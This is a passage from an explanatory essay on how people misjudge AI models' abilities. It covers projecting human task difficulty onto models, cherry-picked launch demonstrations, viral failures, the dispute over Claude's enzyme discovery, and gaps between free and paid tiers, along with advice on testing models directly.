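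People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder. In an experiment, 911 participants each solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. For every ten-percentage-point rise in a problem's difficulty for humans, the estimates fell by about 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

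The slope for ChatGPT may be shallower partly because people believe machines are good at mathematics, which keeps their estimates high at all levels of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the most optimistic tenth of participants who were judging people, the slope was 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. This is some evidence against concluding from the shallower slope that people projected only about half of human difficulty onto ChatGPT.

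Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one further problem, then revised their estimate for a hard problem they had already judged. As the theory predicts, they raised the estimate more after a success on a problem that people find hard, and lowered it more after a failure on one that people find easy. The regression estimates imply that a success on a problem that 90% of people fail raised the estimate by 13 points more than a success on one that 10% fail, and that a failure on the easier problem lowered it by only 6 points more than a failure on the harder one.

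Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A newcomer knows little about how a model works, so a task's difficulty for people is a reasonable first guess at its difficulty for the model. Whether projection misleads depends on the model. If a model's errors rose steadily with human difficulty, someone who projected would predict them well and would learn faster than someone who assumed nothing. The flat pattern found for ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 doesn't show how closely a current model's errors follow human difficulty, so anyone who wants to rely on that link should test for it.

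Researchers can make the same assumption. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in research, when a model's responses resemble a person's, researchers can come to expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. Yet a model may define a metaphor correctly and then do badly at saying which texts contain one, a task that a person who could define a metaphor would find easy. Mancoridis and colleagues named this pattern "potemkin understanding" in 2025.

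### How much one answer should count

Bayes' rule shows how far projection can mislead someone who reasons perfectly in every other way. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that someone being tested is equally likely to be weak or strong at a subject. Among people, the weak fail an easy task 30% of the time and the strong 2% of the time, so a failure is 0.30/0.02 = 15 times as likely from a weak person as from a strong one. Multiplying the odds before the test by this likelihood ratio gives the odds after a failure. Even odds become 15 to 1, or a 94% chance that the person is weak.

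Now suppose that AI models' failures depend less on what people find easy, so that weak models fail the same task 40% of the time and strong ones 18% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40/0.18, or about 2.2, and one failure raises the chance that the model is weak from 50% to only 69%. It would take three or four independent failures by a model to justify the conclusion that one failure by a person justifies.

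To turn this into a prediction, suppose a weak person or model succeeds at a hard task 10% of the time and a strong one 60% of the time.

| | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success on the hard task, before any test | 35% | 35% |
| After one failure on the easy task | 13% | 26% |
| Expected success on the easy task, before any test | 84% | 71% |
| After one success on the hard task | 94% | 79% |

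After one silly mistake, a user who treats the model as a person will lower their estimate of success on the hard task to 13%, when the correct estimate is 26%. After one brilliant answer, the same user will expect 94% success on the easy task, when the correct estimate is 79%. More brilliant answers could raise the correct estimate to at most 82%, because even strong models in this example fail the easy task 18% of the time.

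In practice nobody knows these failure rates for a new model. But the example shows that a user would need to know how often good models make the same small mistake before drawing a large conclusion from it.

### Whether experience corrects the inference

Projection would matter less if people stopped doing it after using an AI system for a while. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having participants make 60 decisions. Each time, participants saw a mathematics problem, gave it to either a person or an AI system, and learned whether the one they had chosen solved it. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI system solved 66% of each type. Participants then decided whether to use people or the AI system for ten more problems of each type.

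The best choice was to use the AI system for the hard problems and people for the easy ones. Someone who fully projects can't settle on that, because they would infer that a system that beats people on hard problems has more ability and should beat them on easy ones too. Projection therefore pushes people towards using the system for everything or for nothing.

Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how they presented the AI system. One group saw "Morgan", with a human-like logo and sample text that appeared as if someone were typing it. The other saw a "black box" described without reference to humans. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI system for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. A smaller share of the Morgan group made the best choice (55%, compared with 73%).

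Those figures come from a sample of only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, people given the black-box description were also less likely to use the AI system for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. The researchers think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the two types "grade school" and "high school" in the smaller sample. The black-box description also lowered people's opinion of the AI system in general. This accounts for part of the drop in using it for everything, but a significant effect remained after the researchers adjusted for people's initial beliefs.

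The mistake led to few extra wrong answers in this experiment. On 20 final problems, the best choice would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI system for everything and 10.1 for using people for everything. Refusing the AI system altogether would therefore have lowered a participant's score far more than overusing it. Even with Morgan, more than half of participants found the best choice, so full projection doesn't describe most of them after 60 decisions.

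*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found a more persistent error. In January 2023, 203 people each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the AI systems to the human partners so that both did about equally well in each topic. Two thirds of participants learned the true scores after every set.

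Participants who got no feedback expected an AI partner to score 3.0 points more than they did, and a human partner only 0.8 points more. Feedback corrected much of this within four to six sets, but expectations then improved more slowly. After all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate human partners.

They also expected an AI partner's scores in different topics to correlate more strongly than a person's, although the true scores correlated about equally for both. After the first round, participants with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low. They came to see some differences between topics, but smaller ones than really existed. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

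This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which one answer usually changed nothing, but a score out of 12 is much more evidence than one answer, and four trivia topics probably seem more alike than two questions drawn from 79 tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalize between subjects when they think ability in one goes with ability in the other, as with mathematics and physics but not mathematics and literature. In the trivia experiment, people saw such links as stronger in a machine than in a person. The AI partners in that experiment were language models that are now very old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalizations to change as they learned more about what models can do.

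### How heavily people weigh the failures they see

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a tendency to stop using fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and to penalise the tools more harshly than a human adviser. Other studies have found that people prefer algorithms to human judgment. Projection might explain some of the conflict, since it can raise or lower people's estimates of the same tool depending on which successes and failures they happen to see.

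Dreyfuss and Raux found that parents reacted strongly to odd mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. The study, run in 2024, used Dewey's real answers. At the time, Dewey could give only answers that people had already checked, but it sometimes misunderstood the question and gave a good answer to a different one. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain whether to install the seat in the front or the back, or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

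The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. Half of the parents saw useless answers that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings, and the other half saw answers to the same questions that were equally useless but seemed unreasonable. The unreasonable answers reduced estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 49% of parents who had seen the reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen the unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot.

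Dewey measured the similarity between questions differently than a person would, so a bizarre answer was poor evidence that it was bad overall, and most of its answers were useful. But the parents couldn't have known that, and from what they had seen, they might reasonably have thought that a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food was worse than one that stays on the subject.

Obvious mistakes also lowered ratings more than subtle ones in a railway study by Müller (2025), *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. In the first experiment, 33 people looked at series of ten images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights showed whom an AI system had supposedly detected, but Müller had made them by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the system 95.0 when it missed nobody, 66.2 when it missed people who were relatively hard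 to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain view. Most of the drop therefore came from missing anyone at all, and missing people in plain view lowered the rating by only about 12 points more.

The position of the missed person mattered more. When the person was hard to see, the rating was 36.3 if they were close to the train and in its path, and 81.9 if far away and out of its path. Müller had told participants that the system couldn't judge danger and that its only job was to detect people, but they still marked it down for failing to prevent a collision. Position may also explain some of the penalty for obvious misses, because people who are hard to see tend to be farther away, where the train could still brake.

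Bad images also lowered the rating of the whole series by more than their share. When the system missed people in plain view, participants' ratings of the ten single images averaged 69.0, but they rated the series as a whole at 53.9. When the system detected everyone, however, they rated it at about 95 whether the scene had one person or more than eight. Many participants started from full marks and took points off, which left them no way to give extra credit for harder scenes.

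### A contrary result

If people assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do, its errors on easy tasks should put them off more than its errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 US adults and found no significant difference. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of increasing or decreasing complexity. The researchers had it make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. After seeing a summary of the results, participants bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so participants did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them.

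More errors lowered the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But people bid $0.23 after seeing errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

The bids also fell less as errors increased than simple arithmetic would suggest, which complicates the idea that people overreact to every failure. If the tool had kept its success rate from the demonstration, a try would have been worth $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. From one error to five, that value fell by 20 cents and the bids fell by 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could do it well.

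Anthis and colleagues suggest that the difference may be missing because people care less about whether a tool fails in a human way than about whether they can tell where it will fail. People know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. The pattern in this experiment was easy to notice because all the errors were at one end of a scale of complexity. Participants who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average bid about the same. The summary may also have contributed, because participants who already had an error rate didn't need to guess one from how silly the errors looked.

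The experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect, since it had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 5 cents or more. In the mathematics experiment, the regression estimate implies that a failure on an easy problem lowered beliefs by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. On a $0.50 reward, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. The two results are therefore compatible in size, even though only one was statistically significant.

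Some other measures did show the expected effect. Participants' general expectations of AI performance worsened significantly more after errors on easy diagrams than on hard ones. Among those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams also lowered bids significantly more than five on hard ones. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs replicating, but it suggests that projection may be strongest in people with the least earlier exposure to AI.

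The experiments support human projection as a description of what people expect before they have much evidence. They give weaker support to the idea that one silly mistake ruins a tool's reputation. The penalty for such mistakes was clear for Dewey, moderate for the train system and undetectable in the diagram bids. The experiments all concern failures that people saw, and failures edited out of a demonstration can't lower anyone's opinion of the tool.

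### Testing each kind of task separately

Users can avoid this error by testing a task directly when doing so takes little effort. Suppose a lawyer tries a model on ten contract summaries and ten requests to count the clauses in a contract. It gets all ten summaries and four of the ten counts right, for an overall rate of 70% that describes neither task. The 95% Wilson intervals are 72% to 100% for summaries and 17% to 69% for counting, so even this small test is enough to separate the two. If the lawyer had tried only the summaries, which take a person far longer, the counting would have seemed safe.

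The two football questions show that deciding which tasks are of the same kind takes some care. A practical rule is to group tasks only if the user would act the same way after a success in any of them, and then to vary the names, numbers and wording within the group. If a small change of wording turns successes into failures, the group needs more trials. Explaining a rule and applying it should count as separate kinds, since a model can do the first well and the second badly.

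A model's success on a hard task is weak evidence that it will succeed on an easy one, though people are tempted to leave easy tasks unchecked after an impressive answer. Someone who has just seen a model prove a theorem should still check whether it can add up a list of expenses.

After a ridiculous failure, the user can try five variants of the failed task to see whether the failure is regular, and then test the model on the tasks that matter to them. If the model can't count the letters in a word but drafts nine good customer letters out of ten, the failure is a reason to avoid using it for counting letters, not for writing to customers. The failure should weigh more heavily when the real work includes the same step.

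A user who writes a forecast beside each task can also note which earlier answers led to it. If the user forecast 90% success at reconciling invoices because the model had done well on tax law, and it succeeds only 50% of the time, the user learns both about the model and about how far to trust that kind of inference. After three or four new kinds of task, the user can see from the notes whether the forecasts tend to be too high after successes on hard tasks or too low after failures on easy ones.

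## Discounting examples that someone else selected

In the parenting study, two useless answers lowered parents' opinion of a chatbot. If the researchers had left those two answers out, the parents would have seen three good answers and had no reason to wonder about others. People who first see a model through a launch video or a friend's screenshot are usually in that position, because somebody ran the model, looked at the results and decided which to pass on. Even if every example is genuine, the viewer can badly misjudge how often the model succeeds.

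### What people make of missing evidence

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people correct for missing evidence when they know exactly why it is missing. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each person saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more draws, favouring those that agreed with the guess. If someone had guessed "above", it showed every remaining draw over 100, and added low ones only if it had fewer than three high ones to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. Enke paid them for accuracy.

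In one task, people whose first draw was 150 then saw 110, 150 and 110, while two draws stayed hidden. The four visible numbers average 130. But both hidden draws had to be below 100, and draws below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. The 74 people in this group estimated 119 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden draw, and estimated 110 on average.

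Enke scored each estimate from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for averaging the visible numbers. Across all eight tasks, people who saw selected draws scored on average 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. About half of the participants who saw selected draws answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those either corrected completely or didn't correct at all, so the average describes few of them.

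The people who didn't correct for the hidden draws seem to have forgotten them rather than misjudged them. When Enke asked directly what draws above or below 100 would average, almost 80% of participants answered correctly. In another version, the computer hid draws at random, so the visible numbers were unbiased, and many participants still averaged only those numbers. A one-line hint to consider the hidden draws lowered the average score from 0.50 to 0.30. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no detectable difference.

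Viewers of a launch video don't know the rule used to choose the clips, so they should find it harder than Enke's participants did to correct for the selection. They may also be more suspicious, because people know that advertisements flatter the product. The experiment can't show which difference matters more.

In theory, suspicion should be a strong defence. Suppose five companies have models that succeed on a task 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and each company can publish its true rate or keep quiet. The company with the 90% model publishes. Buyers will then assume that a silent company's model succeeds about 40% of the time, the average of the other four, so the company with the 70% model publishes too. The same reasoning applies to the 50% model and then the 30% model, until only the company with the 10% model has nothing to gain by publishing. A buyer who reasoned this way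 would take silence as a sign of a very poor model.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. The senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average, so those who withheld information had good reason to expect that doing so would work.

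Jin and colleagues report this lack of scepticism in people who did not get repeated feedback, so more feedback than Enke gave might help. Audiences for AI demonstrations rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn about the discarded attempts.

Expert selection may make the problem worse. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) ran an investment game in which people could learn from others' outcomes. They found strong selection neglect, which was more severe when the others were more sophisticated. This is probably because sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, so their results look better than projects in general. An expert who picks examples for a demonstration could have a similar effect by discarding subtly flawed outputs that a layperson would have kept.

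### The best of twenty tries

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, so its maker will usually have a good example to show.

Suppose a viewer sees one success and wants to know whether the model behind it succeeds 90% or 10% of the time. If the model made only one attempt, the success favours the better model by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. If someone chose it as the best of twenty attempts, the better model would almost certainly have produced at least one success, but the worse model would have done so 88% of the time, so the success favours the better model by only about 1.14 to 1.

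| Attempts made | Chance that the 10% model succeeds at least once | Odds in favour of the 90% model from one shown success | Chance that it is the 90% model, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.14 to 1 | 53% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

More examples don't fix this if someone selected them all. Five flawless clips from five attempts would favour the 90% model over the 10% model by 9⁵, or about 59,000, to 1. But if the company made fifty clips and showed only five flawless ones, the odds fall to less than 2 to 1, because even the 10% model produces five or more flawless clips in fifty attempts 57% of the time.

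Viewers usually don't know how many attempts were made. Someone who thinks one attempt and twenty attempts are equally likely should average the two cases. The 90% model would then have a success to show about 95% of the time and the 10% model about 49%, for odds of roughly 1.9 to 1. A single good example should therefore raise an undecided viewer's confidence that it came from the 90% model from 50% to about 66%.

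Knowing how many attempts were made can reverse the conclusion. If a company reports that the first nine attempts failed and the tenth succeeded, a model with a 10% success rate is a far better explanation than one with a 90% success rate, which would almost never fail nine times in a row.

### Launch examples from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI came close to giving readers what they needed when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 simply continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included a sample that became famous. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a news story, complete with a named biologist and quotations. (The story also described the unicorns as "four-horned".)

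OpenAI's label above the story listed ten tries. OpenAI published eight GPT-2 samples with these labels. Three came from the first try, one from the second, and the others took 5, 10, 25 and 25 tries. That is 70 tries for eight texts, or a success rate of about 11% if every discarded text was a failure. The true rate may have been higher, since "25 tries" could mean the best of 25 rather than the first acceptable one. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training data, and said it could do poorly on technical ones.

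In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking", meaning that staff had also chosen which samples to show, but thought the selection was "not too unrepresentative". Nobody outside the company could check this at first, because OpenAI held back the full model for fear of misuse. In May 2019 it released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and settings, so anyone could draw a random sample.

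In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation with LaMDA, a Google language model, as evidence that it was sentient. His introduction said that he and a collaborator had combined several sessions and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies. Their questions also shaped the result. Reinecke and colleagues quote one in which Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, then asked whether that was true. They suggest that such questions confirmed what he already believed. The transcript was decent evidence that LaMDA could converse fluently on a theme its user supplied. A reader would have needed sessions with leading questions that assumed LaMDA was not sentient to learn whether its answers reflected anything beyond that theme.

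In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They gave the model unusual tasks that were unlikely to be in its training data, such as writing code to draw a unicorn or explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. They also reported failures in arithmetic and planning, and acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal.

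Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of GPT-4, because the public one had been trained further. The critic Gary Marcus objected that nobody could judge the claims without knowing what was in the training data. This is a strong objection, because a task is new to the model only if the training data contained nothing like it. Many of the examples were also single outputs to prompts the researchers had invented. They were good evidence that GPT-4 could do a surprising range of things, which later users confirmed, but they gave little indication of how reliably it did any of them.

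Google's video of its Gemini model, released in December 2023, misled viewers about the conditions of the test. A person drew a duck, moved cups around and made hand gestures, while a voice appeared to comment on the scene as it happened. Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage. It had disclosed in the video's description that it reduced the delays and shortened the answers. In the video, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but according to Google's account, the prompt contained pictures of all three gestures and a hint that it was a game.

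A viewer could have heavily discounted the Gemini video as the best of many attempts and still have misjudged the model, because the video showed a different task from the one the model had performed. The model had recognised a game from three chosen photographs and a hint, which is much easier than following live video and deciding when to speak, as it appeared to do in the video.

### How far people guided the enzyme search

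Human help was also the main question in a dispute over a scientific discovery in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described an enzyme system reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knew what the new system did. Anthropic wrote that its model Claude had discovered it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". ABC Color's *Anthropic presenta un nuevo sistema enzimático descubierto con ayuda de su IA* (2026) reported that about 950 Claude agents had analysed DNA for 21 hours. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reported that they had identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study.

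Bassi (2026) repeated the claim in a slightly stronger form in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, telling readers of Smithsonian magazine that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, came forward. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reported that he had worked on the same system for four years, that his team had often used Claude in that work, and that he suspected the discovery had drawn on his team's work. Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, according to a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

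By October, Mestre was calling the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, according to Hunt's (2026) CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search beyond what Anthropic suggested.

The match with Mestre's work makes it more likely that the enzyme system is real, since two groups found it, but it doesn't show how much Claude contributed. Anthropic could have announced the same discovery whether the agents searched almost independently or biologists steered them towards a promising part of the data. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see the instructions that people gave the agents and know who chose this type of enzyme, who set the criteria for cutting 3,500 candidates to 20, and who picked the one that Anthropic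 announced.

Sifting candidates was the job, so the 3,480 rejected ones are not failed attempts in the sense of the earlier table. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many searches like this one Anthropic ran and how many of them found something that specialists considered new. Unless Claude had somehow absorbed the Copenhagen results, the episode supports a more modest claim, that Claude agents, with some direction from biologists, can search a very large body of DNA data in a day and find something that a specialist thought worth years of work.

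### Failures that go viral

People also select failures. In 2024 many users shared screenshots of chatbots counting two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. In another popular example, someone who wants to wash their car says the car wash is nearby and asks whether to walk or drive. Walking is the wrong answer because the car has to get there too.

Screenshots of a model failing easy questions are subject to the same arithmetic as selected successes. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time and 300 people ask it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer. If 10,000 people ask, about 100 will have a wrong answer to post, and the rest will have nothing to share. The screenshots are funny because the questions are so easy, and human projection makes them look like evidence of general stupidity.

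The questions are also selected, because users invent thousands of trick questions and only the ones that produce silly answers spread. A model might therefore fail a viral question every time and still do well on nearly all the others. The strawberry error was systematic because language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, not one letter at a time.

Unlike most launch demonstrations, a viral failure is easy to test. Anyone can ask the model the same question ten times, each in a new conversation, and record the version and mode. The mode changed the result when Karpathy had Grok 3 count letters. Screenshots often omit the mode, along with any earlier messages in which the user told the model to answer badly. Changing the details of a widely shared question is also useful. If the model now says to drive to the car wash but recommends walking to the garage for a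 tyre change, it may have learned the famous example without getting better at that kind of problem.

### When one example is enough

A single selected success is weak evidence of a model's success rate, but it can show that an ability exists. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, along with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. The proof implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

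One correct proof shows that OpenAI's system had some chance of producing such a proof, whether it succeeded on the first attempt or the thousandth. Any failed attempts would matter for estimating how often it would succeed on fifty other open problems of similar difficulty. The proof doesn't establish that rate, and OpenAI had every reason to announce a success and not mention any problems its system failed to solve.

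This reasoning works only when luck can't plausibly explain the success. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 99.7% chance of getting it right at least once in twenty tries, so one correct answer is not evidence of ability. Random guessing would not produce a long, correct proof. The model must also have done the work itself. If a mathematician supplied the central idea, the example shows what the model can do with a mathematician's help, which may be valuable but is a different ability.

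One failure can also be enough to disprove a claim, but only the claim that the model never fails. That may be the claim that matters for a pump controller or a drug-dosing system. If an ability would be dangerous, such as breaking into a bank's network, a defender may only need to know that the model succeeded once in a thousand attempts.

### Questions to ask about a demonstration

Enke's hint cut neglect by nearly half without giving participants any new information, so asking what is missing should help even when nobody answers. If a company could easily answer and doesn't, the viewer should somewhat lower their estimate of the model's capability. Silence from a friend who forwards a screenshot is weaker evidence, because the friend may not have counted.

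- How many attempts were there? The answer should include attempts with other prompts and other versions, and what became of them. "It took a few tries" is more useful than silence, but "4 of 30" allows a calculation.
- Who chose the task, and when? A task that an outsider sets in advance is much stronger evidence than one that the company picked after seeing what worked. It also helps to know which tasks the company tried and dropped.
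- What did people contribute? Hints, corrections midway and the choice of the best answer all count. A full record of the prompts would have settled most of the argument about the enzyme search.
- What did someone edit? Cuts, shortened answers and removed delays can turn one task into another, as they did in the Gemini video. An uncut recording of one attempt is often more informative than a polished film of ten.
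- What did it cost? Suppose each attempt costs $5 and takes an expert half an hour to check. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will need ten attempts on average, or $50 and five hours of the expert's time for each success. That is cheap for a new theorem and absurd for a customer email.
- Can outsiders see a random sample of outputs? The first twenty outputs in order would do, if the company fixed the tasks and settings beforehand. If 18 of the 20 are good, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from about 70% to 97%, which is far more than anyone can learn from the best one.

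## Checking that the model you tried is the model being judged

Even a random sample of outputs is evidence only about the model that produced them, with the tools and settings it had at the time. A person can test ChatGPT carefully and form an accurate opinion that is wrong a year later because the name now refers to a different model. People can also misjudge a model they have never used by assuming it is like one they have used. Suppose one colleague types questions into a free app while another pays for an agent, a model that works through long tasks by itself, for example by writing and running programs. They may disagree about what "AI" can do because each is correctly describing a different system.

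### Karpathy's two causes

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy offered an explanation for such arguments in a post on X, quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026). He wrote of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability" and named two causes.

Karpathy first pointed to how recently people had used AI and which tier they had used. He said many had tried the free tier of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. They laughed at its invented facts and odd mistakes, and at viral videos of its voice mode failing simple questions, including one about a car wash. Karpathy accepted that the failures were real but objected that free and outdated models don't reflect what the newest agents can do, especially the programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

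The second cause would remain even if everyone paid $200 a month for the strongest models. Karpathy argued that models had improved most dramatically at technical work, and much less at searching, writing or giving advice. He gave two reasons, quoted in Willison (2026). Companies improve models with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, and it works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. Essays are much harder to score. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so companies assign more of their staff to improving models at it.

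Karpathy concluded that two groups were talking past each other. The first judged AI by asking free or old models everyday questions. The second paid for the newest agents and used them professionally in fields such as programming, mathematics and research, where they saw agents complete work they would have expected to take days or weeks. The second group took the models' abilities, their rate of improvement and the consequences for computer security much more seriously. Both sets of observations could be true, since the voice mode could "fumble the dumbest questions" while Codex spent an hour restructuring an entire code base.

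Willison added that many people don't realise how weak the model behind the voice mode is. An AI you can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest one, but in April 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. When Willison asked for its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), the reply was April 2024. OpenAI may have replaced that model since.

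### Testing the explanation

Karpathy was describing posts in his own social media feed, and he belongs to the second group. His two groups differ in both access and work, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. A proper test would also include people who use the newest agents for recipes and letters, and people who program with free models. Researchers would ask everyone which model they last used, when, and for what.

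In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a 2026 survey, most people who didn't use generative AI tools had a negative opinion of the technology's capabilities, while users overwhelmingly had a positive one. This fits the idea that unfavourable views often come from little or no direct experience. But only 6.5% of the participants were non-users, and people who think a tool is useless have little reason to try it, so low opinions may cause low use. The survey also grouped users by self-rated proficiency, which doesn't indicate their tier or the age of the model they had tried. Casual users were overwhelmingly positive too, so light use doesn't generally leave people unimpressed.

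Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a survey of over 2,000 US adults that included subscription tier. People with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free tiers, and people who paid for their own subscriptions fell in between. Better access and professional use therefore tend to go together, as they do in Karpathy's second group. But this finding doesn't show how capable people think AI is.

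People can also have a low opinion of AI for reasons unrelated to its capability. Axios describes a third camp, "resisters", who understand AI and want no part of it. A survey that measures only whether people feel positive about AI would group them with people who underestimate it.

### How many people pay

Bank data give a rough idea of how many people pay for a stronger model. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) found that 2% of the bank's customer households were paying for a generative AI subscription by early 2026. That share had risen by about 155% in a year, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of that bank's households were paying, with median spending of $20. About 7% of the paying households spent more than $100, or roughly one in 500 of all the bank's households.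 By comparison, about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

More than 2% or 3% of Americans may have used a strong model. Illingworth (2026) points out in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* that each bank counted only its own customers, and that neither figure includes the subscriptions companies buy in bulk. Such subscriptions are common. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 employed Americans who had used AI for work in the past week, a third had used a service that their employer paid for or provided, and another 11% had used both an employer's service and a personal one. Data on household payments would miss the employer's service in all these cases.

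Free users may also get a better model for part of a session. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (June 2026) reported that free users of ChatGPT could send its default model ten messages every five hours before OpenAI moved them to a weaker one. Subscribers paying $20 a month could send up to 1,280 messages a day before the same switch. If the default model gets 90% of someone's questions right and the weaker one 60%, a free user who asks twenty questions within five hours can expect 15 correct answers, a 75% success rate that matches neither model's accuracy. The weaker model's answers also come last, when a recency effect would give them extra weight.

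A paying subscriber may still not have seen the best a company offers. They may use only the voice mode, leave the reasoning setting off, or never open the included programming agent.

### How fast an accurate impression ages

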